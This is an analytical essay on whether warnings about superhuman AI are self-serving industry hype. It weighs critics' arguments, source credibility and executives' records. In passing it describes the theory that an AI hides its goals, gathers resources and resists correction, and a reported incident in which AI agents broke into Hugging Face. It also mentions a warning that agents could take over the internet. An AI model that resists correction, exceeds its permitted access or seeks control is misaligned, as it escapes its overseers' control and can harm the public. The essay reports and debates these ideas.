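# Are warnings about superhuman AI self-serving hype? The critique and the capability evidence

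## The hype critique and what it claims

Some people who build artificial intelligence warn that it may soon outperform humans at nearly everything and could then kill everyone. The hype critique holds that these warnings are exaggerated and serve the people who issue them. Scholars, investors and journalists have made versions of this critique for years. It drew the attention of presidents and senators in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from an AI company.

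The researcher, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, after four months there and a longer spell at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI model's behaviour match what people want.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling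 with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he thought the risk from current systems was low.

Other insiders joined in. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that the more senior the employee, the greater the worry tends to be, while a Pentagon official dismissed the whole thing as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. And within days critics were calling it a sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a product that might end the world is, if nothing else, a powerful product. (Anthropic's sale in November raised $81.3 billion, on a prospectus that itself mentioned existential risks to humanity, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*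 (2026).)

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote in his thread that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he gave up only part of his financial stake in AI companies.

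Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. A calculator doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at narrow tasks such as finding square roots. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster that kills millions would not by itself qualify. A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The half-joking notation p(doom) refers to a person's stated probability that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable damage.

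Hubinger's figure is a p(doom) with a deadline. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that such numbers sound like expert estimates even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. That seems right about the number's precision, but it doesn't show whether the number is too high or too low, and the same lack of a track record also counts against putting the chance at zero.

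### The warnings and the replies, 2014 to 2023

The modern warnings are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The best-known reply, from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was about timing. He compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to those it called alarmists.

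A philosopher and a physicist had no AI to sell, so it was hard to accuse them of salesmanship. That changed when OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Richard Seymour recalls in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of what AI might do was part of the case for founding the company, and that the founders wanted a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. From then on, many of the people warning about AI also ran or worked for the companies building it, and most of the later suspicion comes from that overlap.

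In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, whose signers asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No pause followed. In a reply written with two co-authors, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and come from the people and corporations who deploy it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

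Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview for PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the people giving the warning to men who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they have no intention of having, but added in an email to the same magazine that most of the people giving it mean well.

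Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was describing outside critics, the academics and journalists who accepted a company's boasts about its power and then worried about them in print. By 2026 the meaning had shifted. Seymour applies the term to insiders, and Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the technology. Vinsel's complaint is therefore that critics are credulous, while Jones's is that executives are advertising.

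### Five claims

The phrase "self-serving hype" packs several assertions together. Separately, they are these:

1. Capability is exaggerated: AI cannot do what the warnings presuppose, and will not soon.
2. The speakers profit from the warnings, in money, influence or favourable rules.
3. The warnings divert law and attention from present harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or that people say it causes, such as bias, surveillance, job loss, fraud and energy use.
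4. The worry belongs to a small circle with peculiar beliefs.
5. Therefore the danger can be dismissed.

Any of the first four claims can be true while the others are false. A company may profit from an accurate warning, and someone with no financial stake may give a false one. Even a correct warning could draw attention away from present harms. The fifth claim is a conclusion drawn from the other four, but only the claim about capability bears on it directly. How far a speaker's interest should lower trust is a separate question. Critics seldom distinguish these claims, and hardly any argue all five with equal force.

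### Who presses which claim

Critics on the left focus mainly on profit and diversion. Seymour argues in Jacobin that a technology able to destroy everyone also seems to deserve a massive share of society's resources. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe every word, and he accuses no one of lying. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes a similar case about press coverage and investors, and considers the environmental damage the companies do the greater threat. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging organisation Signal, said in 2023 that the industry figures who had signed the warnings could pause AI themselves if they wanted to.

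Seymour also attacks the theory behind the warnings, which he traces to Bostrom. Roughly, the theory is that a machine can become very capable whatever its goals are, and training may leave it with a goal its designers never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the machine off or edits it, so the machine has a reason to hide the goal, gather resources and resist correction, until humans are in its way. Seymour objects to the word "goal". He argues that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, because observers find it convenient to describe regular behaviour that way, and that such a description has no causal power. On his account, criti-hype depends on treating the description as a real inner cause without saying so.

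This objection works well against talk of malevolent machines, but less well against the danger itself. A thermostat heats the house without having an inner life. Safety depends on whether a system behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended end, in many situations and despite obstacles. Researchers can settle that through experiments, but not by deciding what "goal" means.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR press the claim about capability hardest. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat promises of utopia and predictions of extinction as part of the same sales effort, since both assume superhuman machines are coming. After Coxon's resignation, Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball (2026) uses the remark in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* to argue that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Knowing how to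 train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how civilisations end, but it is hard to name anyone who would be, and people who train models do know something about how fast the models improve. They also work with new systems weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out, so outsiders can't see some of what alarms them.

The claim about the small circle comes from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2023 coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes the label as a way of tracing these subcultures to shared traditions and assumptions. Effective altruism, the best known of them, began as an attempt to use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good, and many of its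 followers came to rank AI among the gravest risks. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the resulting outlook cult-like. She also concedes that many of its conclusions now pass for settled fact in mainstream discussion, which weakens the charge that it is fringe. Surveys can measure how widely AI researchers at large share the worry.

In September 2026 the same claim appeared on the American right. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that prominent figures around President Donald Trump had made effective altruism their target. An X account with links to the Department of War posted a picture of the president with his fist raised and the promise that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The two camps agree about the small circle and almost nothing else. Gebru and Torres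 want tighter control of the companies, while the administration mostly wants less talk of control.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, focuses on the favourable rules that AI companies could gain. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging companies to slow down and asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, so that they could discuss how. Sacks answered that safety is a company's basic duty and that it felt as if the firms were bargaining with the government over it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's exit. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism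 Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) alleges much the same about a network of effective altruists, but grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Even an organised campaign could be sincere, since people often organise publicity for things they believe.

The investor Marc Andreessen had made the argument about rules in 2023, comparing AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers profited from. He cast some AI executives as the bootleggers, hoping for regulation that only large firms can afford to meet. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which firms steer regulation meant to restrain them towards their own interests. Andreessen's firm backs start-ups that such rules would burden, so he has a stake too.

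Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, and that Amodei is "deluded". He blamed the summer's security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, on badly designed test environments. But LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, that weakens the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch.

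In 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, argues that alarming disclosures also make a model look powerful, because nobody fears losing control of a weak one. In the current market, investors may pay more for technology that seems dangerous. Disclosures can have these effects even if the people making them don't intend it. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked too embarrassing to be planned publicity. These are all judgements about how investors and customers react, and no measurements are offered to support them.

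The Center for AI Safety does not fit easily with the view that those who warn about AI and those who sell it share one interest. It organised the 2023 extinction statement. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale, it published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announcing that it had signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build what it warns about.

LeCun dismisses the danger, at least of extinction, and Trump has dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. Sacks calls the alarm a panic, but he also says the companies should slow down on their own if safety requires it, and he likes the idea of independent audits. Jones mocks the round numbers but still considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure serious risks.

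The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, holds the most careful position of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that staff at the frontier companies believe what they say, and defends Coxon against false stories about his career. He accepts many real risks, including the concentration of power in a few firms, which he thinks a decade of doom talk has made worse because each new warning brings in more investment. But he rejects the extinction claim. He writes that even given a superintelligent machine with a motive, somebody has to explain how it would kill every human, and that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

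That demand is reasonable, and the people issuing the warnings should meet it. But Marcus's title denies a prediction that neither Coxon nor Hubinger quite made. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's figure, which covers a longer period, implies that survival is more likely than not. Marcus also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so his disagreement with Hubinger is partly about when it will arrive and how much it could do.

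## What a speaker's self-interest can and cannot show

The claim about profit can be true even if nobody is lying. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, replies that a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". Serazio argues that AI companies need everyone to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful, because it costs an enormous amount to build, their plans for earning the money back are still speculative, and the bets pay off only if people adopt a technology that many of them dislike. In Serazio's view, saying that a product could kill everyone encourages that belief, because it implies that the product could do almost anything else.

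Others had made the point before him. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers because fearsome power is what it sells. According to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls it "doom trolling" when companies solemnly describe the harms their models will cause and act as if they can't prevent them.

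Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give the academic version of the critique in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. In a classic moral panic, the press and the authorities exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes instead from the executives, chief scientists and investors behind the product, who also ask for huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy infrastructure and looser environmental oversight. Seymour adds in Jacobin that the danger also gives the companies a reason to carry on, because they can argue that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

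That explains well how a warning could benefit a company financially, but it is weaker evidence that warnings do, since none of these writers measures their effect on sales or share prices. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which are very different from warnings of extinction.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation that lie so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype can go on attracting money for years. Warnings without a date are just as hard to check. Coxon and Hubinger did give dates, but a prediction of extinction can be confirmed only when it is too late, so a listener who wants to test it earlier has to look at the smaller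 predictions that lead up to it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

After the economist Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he was puzzled to find that companies didn't always oppose costly rules. Some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains why, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

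The two groups need not like each other or even talk. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers needed the Baptists' moral case because their own financial interest might never have been enough to get the law passed. Yandle's older example is the London weavers, who got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London dimensions. Yandle looked back on the theory sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and called it "perhaps novel but crude".

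The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains who backs a rule and why the rule lasts, but it has no bearing on whether alcohol is harmful. A doctor would study that by examining livers, and the bootlegger's profits from a ban on sales wouldn't change what she found.

Andreessen used this model to compare AI regulation to Prohibition in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. His main precedent is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted a law to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the big banks captured the law and grew much larger.

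People who borrow the essay's argument tend to leave out Andreessen's concession that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He also allows that the Baptists may be right and still provide cover for the bootleggers. He then impugns their motives anyway, on the grounds that the extinction theory is untestable. He says that AI builders who confess that their work is dangerous are claiming credit for their own importance, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement is a cult. His much shorter argument on the merits is that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and will no more want to kill anyone than a toaster will. That is close to Seymour's argument about the thermostat and has the same weakness.

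### Judging a claim by its origin

The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and benzene does have that structure. Someone who rejected the idea because of the dream would commit the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The example appears in *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superhuman AI. But he adds that people change their minds less often than they think, so someone who learns that an idea came from a flawed source has good reason to examine it again.

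In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) explains when a belief's origin is evidence about whether it is true. A belief is probably true if it comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight with good eyes. It is harder to infer from a belief's source that the belief is false. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable but still right half the time. The inference requires a source that is wrong more often than right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable" and thinks is rare.

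He also defends a kind of reasoning common in arguments about AI. The people who build these systems are frightened, and the best explanation seems to be that they have seen something frightening. Inferring the cause of a belief in this way is legitimate, but so is replying with a better explanation of the belief. If money, status or like-minded colleagues would have produced the same fear anyway, the fear is no longer evidence of danger. The charge of self-interest therefore works well against the argument that everyone should be worried because insiders are, but it doesn't affect arguments that don't depend on insiders' opinions.

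Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard motives as mostly a distraction. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the book's website, they write that questions about what the executives are up to "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". The danger may or may not be real, whether warnings are profitable or ruinous. They concede that motives can reveal "a little" about how far to trust the executives, but they beg readers to look at the arguments about AI instead.

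They are right about the facts, but their advice helps only people who can follow it. Specialists disagree on the technical question of whether training is likely to leave a model with goals that nobody intended. A senator or a voter may have only an afternoon to study that question, and will still have to decide whom to believe.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the novice/expert problem, in which a novice must decide which expert to believe. A listener sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed has some reason to believe a man nearby who describes the make and colour of each passing car. If she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, she loses that reason, even though the cars are the same. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts: how they argue against each other, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their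 past record, and their interests and biases. It is therefore reasonable to ask about an expert's interests, along with the other four. According to *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical essay on the same problem, a listener whose interests differ from the expert's should take the possibility of deception seriously, but she can't conclude that he is deceiving her.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of evidence themselves. Their reply stresses that researchers with "zero corporate incentives" were warning about AI years before these companies existed, and that the two of them told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. It also mentions a Nobel laureate, a trickle of whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers. All of that is relevant. But if the lack of a corporate incentive makes a warning more credible, then having one must make it less credible, at least for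 a listener who can't check the reasoning. (The two authors have a book to sell as well, though they held these views long before they wrote it.)

### How much a warning should count: an illustration

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much difference a speaker's self-interest makes. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

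Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. Suppose also that an AI company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger is real and, because warnings help it sell, with 60% probability if it is not. In 1,000 equally likely cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 90 of them. It would also warn in 540 of the 900 safe cases. The danger is real in 90 of the 630 cases with a warning, so hearing one raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

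Now suppose the warning comes from an expert with nothing to gain, who would speak up with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. She warns in 50 dangerous worlds and 90 safe ones, so the danger is real in about 36% of the worlds where she warns. She is less likely than the company to warn about a real danger, but her warning is stronger evidence because she rarely warns when there is no danger.

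The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Multiplying the listener's odds by this ratio gives her new odds. If she starts at 1 to 9, or 10%, a ratio of 1.5 moves her to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. A warning from a salesman who would give it whether or not the danger was real has a ratio of 1, so it leaves her odds unchanged.

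| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an interest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 36% |
| Pure salesman | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

The salesman's warning is worthless as evidence, so the listener returns to the 10% estimate she had before she heard it. That estimate didn't depend on him, so learning that he is a salesman gives her no reason to lower it further. A speaker's self-interest can justify disregarding a warning, but it isn't evidence of safety.

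The warning would push her belief below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one, like Klement's anti-reliable source. A company might behave this way if it hid real dangers for fear of lawsuits and talked freely only about dangers it thought imaginary. If it warned with probability 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it was not, its warning would lower her belief to about 5%. But a critic who argues this needs evidence of concealment, and a profit motive alone is not enough.

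Silence can also be evidence. The company in the first row stays quiet in 10 dangerous worlds and 360 safe ones, so its silence would lower her belief to about 3%. The salesman's silence, like his warning, would leave her belief unchanged. So a critic who considers a company's warnings worthless can't be reassured when the company stops giving them.

A sincere person can have a ratio of 1, because the ratio depends on the conditions under which they would give the warning, not on whether they mean it. If a company hires mainly people who already fear AI, its employees will be sincerely frightened whether or not AI is dangerous. Seymour can therefore accept that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere without giving up his argument.

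If ten employees each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a listener who treats the warnings as independent would raise her belief from 10% to more than 85%. She shouldn't treat them as independent if the employees are colleagues who have seen the same internal tests and read the same essays, because their warnings are then closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

It is hard to estimate how much more likely a company is to warn about a dangerous technology than a harmless one. Calling a company's warnings pure salesmanship implies that it would have warned just as strongly about a harmless technology, and how it behaves towards different audiences gives some clues about whether that is true. Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence. It ran a commercial in July 2026 that implied AI could kill everyone, according to Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill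 Us All*. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that its share prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. If fear attracted investors, we would expect the prospectus to emphasise the danger more, although lawyers have a large say in what goes into a prospectus.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A costly signal is a statement or act that hurts the person who makes it. It is evidence of what the speaker believes, because people seldom accept harm to themselves for a claim they think is false. A warning that brings in a regulator or loses the speaker a job is therefore stronger evidence of belief than one that attracts investors.

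凤凰网 reports that Anthony Ha, an editor at TechCrunch, distinguishes Coxon from the executives on this ground. Ha argues that Coxon made a career sacrifice for his judgement by resigning. Such a public resignation also brings attention and perhaps other work. Still, it seems unlikely that someone would leave Anthropic shortly before its share sale over a belief he didn't hold.

When people sacrifice something to take a position, that is better evidence that they believe it than that it is true. Klement imagines a politician who loses campaign contributions because of her stand on gun control. We might admire her courage, he writes, but it would be a fallacy to infer that her position is correct. Marcus similarly argues that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies are thinking, having spent about three years there, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise.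 Coxon's resignation makes him a more credible witness to his colleagues' fears. It adds much less support to his forecast that AI could kill everyone, because sincere people often make bad forecasts.

For companies, Andreessen's advice in the a16z essay is to "watch their actions, not their words". The obvious costly step would be to stop building, and the companies that warn have kept going. This counts against them, but less than it seems to, because an executive who believed that a worse company would take his place might keep building, just as one who was only trying to sell a product would. That belief also deserves suspicion, since it justifies the most profitable choice.

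Smaller sacrifices would be easier to interpret, such as delaying a product that rivals are about to match or publishing an embarrassing test result. When a company asks for regulation, Yandle's model suggests looking at who would bear the cost. A bootlegger would want a rule that burdens small competitors. Support for a rule that costs the company more than its rivals is harder to attribute to greed.

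### Those who profit from reassurance

The same test applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, opens his essay with the "good news" that AI will not destroy the world and may save it. Suppose an investor would say this with probability 0.9 if AI is safe and 0.6 if it is dangerous, which is the same bias as the company's in the other direction. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 of them dangerous, he reassures the listener in 810 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones, so her belief in danger falls from 10% to about 7%. If he would say it whether or not AI is safe, her belief stays at 10%. His financial interest doesn't raise her estimate of the danger in either case.

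Andreessen's own rule is stricter, since he writes that anyone who gets a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor who gains from light regulation is probably one too. *The Precautionary Empire*, from his firm a16z, uses the model of bootleggers and Baptists to explain why the firm built its own political programme. The firm presents the programme as a defence of new companies against established ones and doesn't apply the model to itself, although campaigns against regulation can also bring together sincere believers and people who stand to make money.

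Reassurance can also go against a speaker's interests. If a safety researcher concluded that the danger was small and said so, knowing that it would end her grants, her opinion would deserve more weight than an investor's optimism. An investor who warned people about his own holdings would deserve similar weight.

A speaker's interests can also change. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* observes that AI executives once told Congress how frightening their technology was and are now telling everyone to calm down. A critic can say the alarm impressed investors and the calm is meant to limit a backlash, and both explanations may well be true. But if profit explains the warnings and the reassurances equally well, it gives a listener no reason to believe one over the other.

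## What AI companies tell investors and the public

One version of the hype critique makes a testable prediction. If talk of extinction sells AI, the people who gain most from selling AI should talk that way, and do so more as the stakes rise.

The journalist Garrison Lovely ran something close to this test in December 2024 by reviewing what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly acknowledged that AI could cause it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been warning about it for over a decade. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it, although the AI boom had made their companies much richer. The market value of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large models, rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

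| Executive | Company | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | In 2023, that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | In 2016, that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | In 2018, that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | In 2023, that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" |
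| Tim Cook | Apple | In 2023, when asked about extinction, that AI needed regulation |

Lovely found exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that humanity might someday lose control of the technology. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which an executive with a great deal to gain from AI thought that fear was bad for business. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

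Huang and Zuckerberg have since shifted their views slightly, without becoming more alarmed. In Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. A month later Zuckerberg, who had come to expect superhuman AI, published a letter promoting its benefits. He promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but conceded that it would raise new safety concerns.

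This evidence counts heavily against the idea that the technology industry as a whole spreads fear of extinction to make money. The critique could still apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides frontier AI and have had to raise huge sums from investors. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, have other businesses that an alarmed legislature could damage. If warnings help the first kind of company and hurt the second, a critic would expect the split Lovely describes. We would also expect it if the warnings were sincere, because people who thought AI would matter more than anything else, for good or ill, were the most likely to start companies devoted to it.

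Timing can help separate these explanations. If chief executives use fear to raise money, they should sound most frightened while fundraising.

### Sam Altman's changes of tone

Altman's record is the most useful here because it is long and he has changed his tone more than once. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes. That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", a phrase that Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes.

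In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his line from 2015 and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. He said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" only after Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that he still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. If Altman had come to promote fears of extinction, he passed up a good opportunity when Blumenthal read the line. Two weeks later, though, he signed the extinction statement.

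After that he grew calmer. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" never mentioned extinction, and the only specific drawback it named was disruption to labour markets. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which Mowshowitz criticises line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, said that "the takeoff has started" and that life so far was much less weird than one might expect. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, his word for the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, but that this didn't mean the end of the world (Fortune, 2026). In another post that year he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", which Platformer remarked that he and his fellow chief executives had supplied for a decade.

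The warnings resumed in September 2026, the week Coxon resigned. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Altman discussed the danger together with the timing of OpenAI's share sale. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he said even a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable, that he didn't know how anyone could arrive at such a figure, and that it was a bad time to go public with "everything happening with safety". Two days later, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported him saying that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways.

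This is close to the reverse of what the narrower hype critique predicts. Altman made reassuring statements while OpenAI raised record sums, and expressed alarm when he postponed the largest sale. Lovely, writing before the latest change in tone, thought growing companies had simply come under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators to sound less frightening.

Altman's record could still be explained by a suspicious account in which he used fear to attract people and money in 2015, dropped it once he no longer needed it, and returned to it when the public became frightened and calm began to look careless. But that account no longer supports the claim that alarm in particular is what sells. From 2015 to 2026, Altman has insisted, with little change, that AI will be immensely powerful. That claim does help to sell AI, and he has made it just as confidently in essays that don't mention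 extinction.

Amodei's record fits the prediction better. He too was optimistic for a time, and in October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. Yet he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks from filing to sell shares, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Anthropic's warnings therefore did grow stronger as its financial stakes rose. But AI models also became much more capable over the same period, so a sincerely worried person would have given stronger warnings too.

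### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and the "risk factors" that could cause investors to lose money. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The same section took up 38 pages in the filing of Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI.

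*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares how many words companies used to describe their risk factors. Anthropic used 69,800, and Meta used 15,600 when it went public. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second in the comparison with 50,400, although quantum computers are not widely considered a threat to humanity. Length alone is therefore poor evidence that a company thinks its technology is that dangerous.

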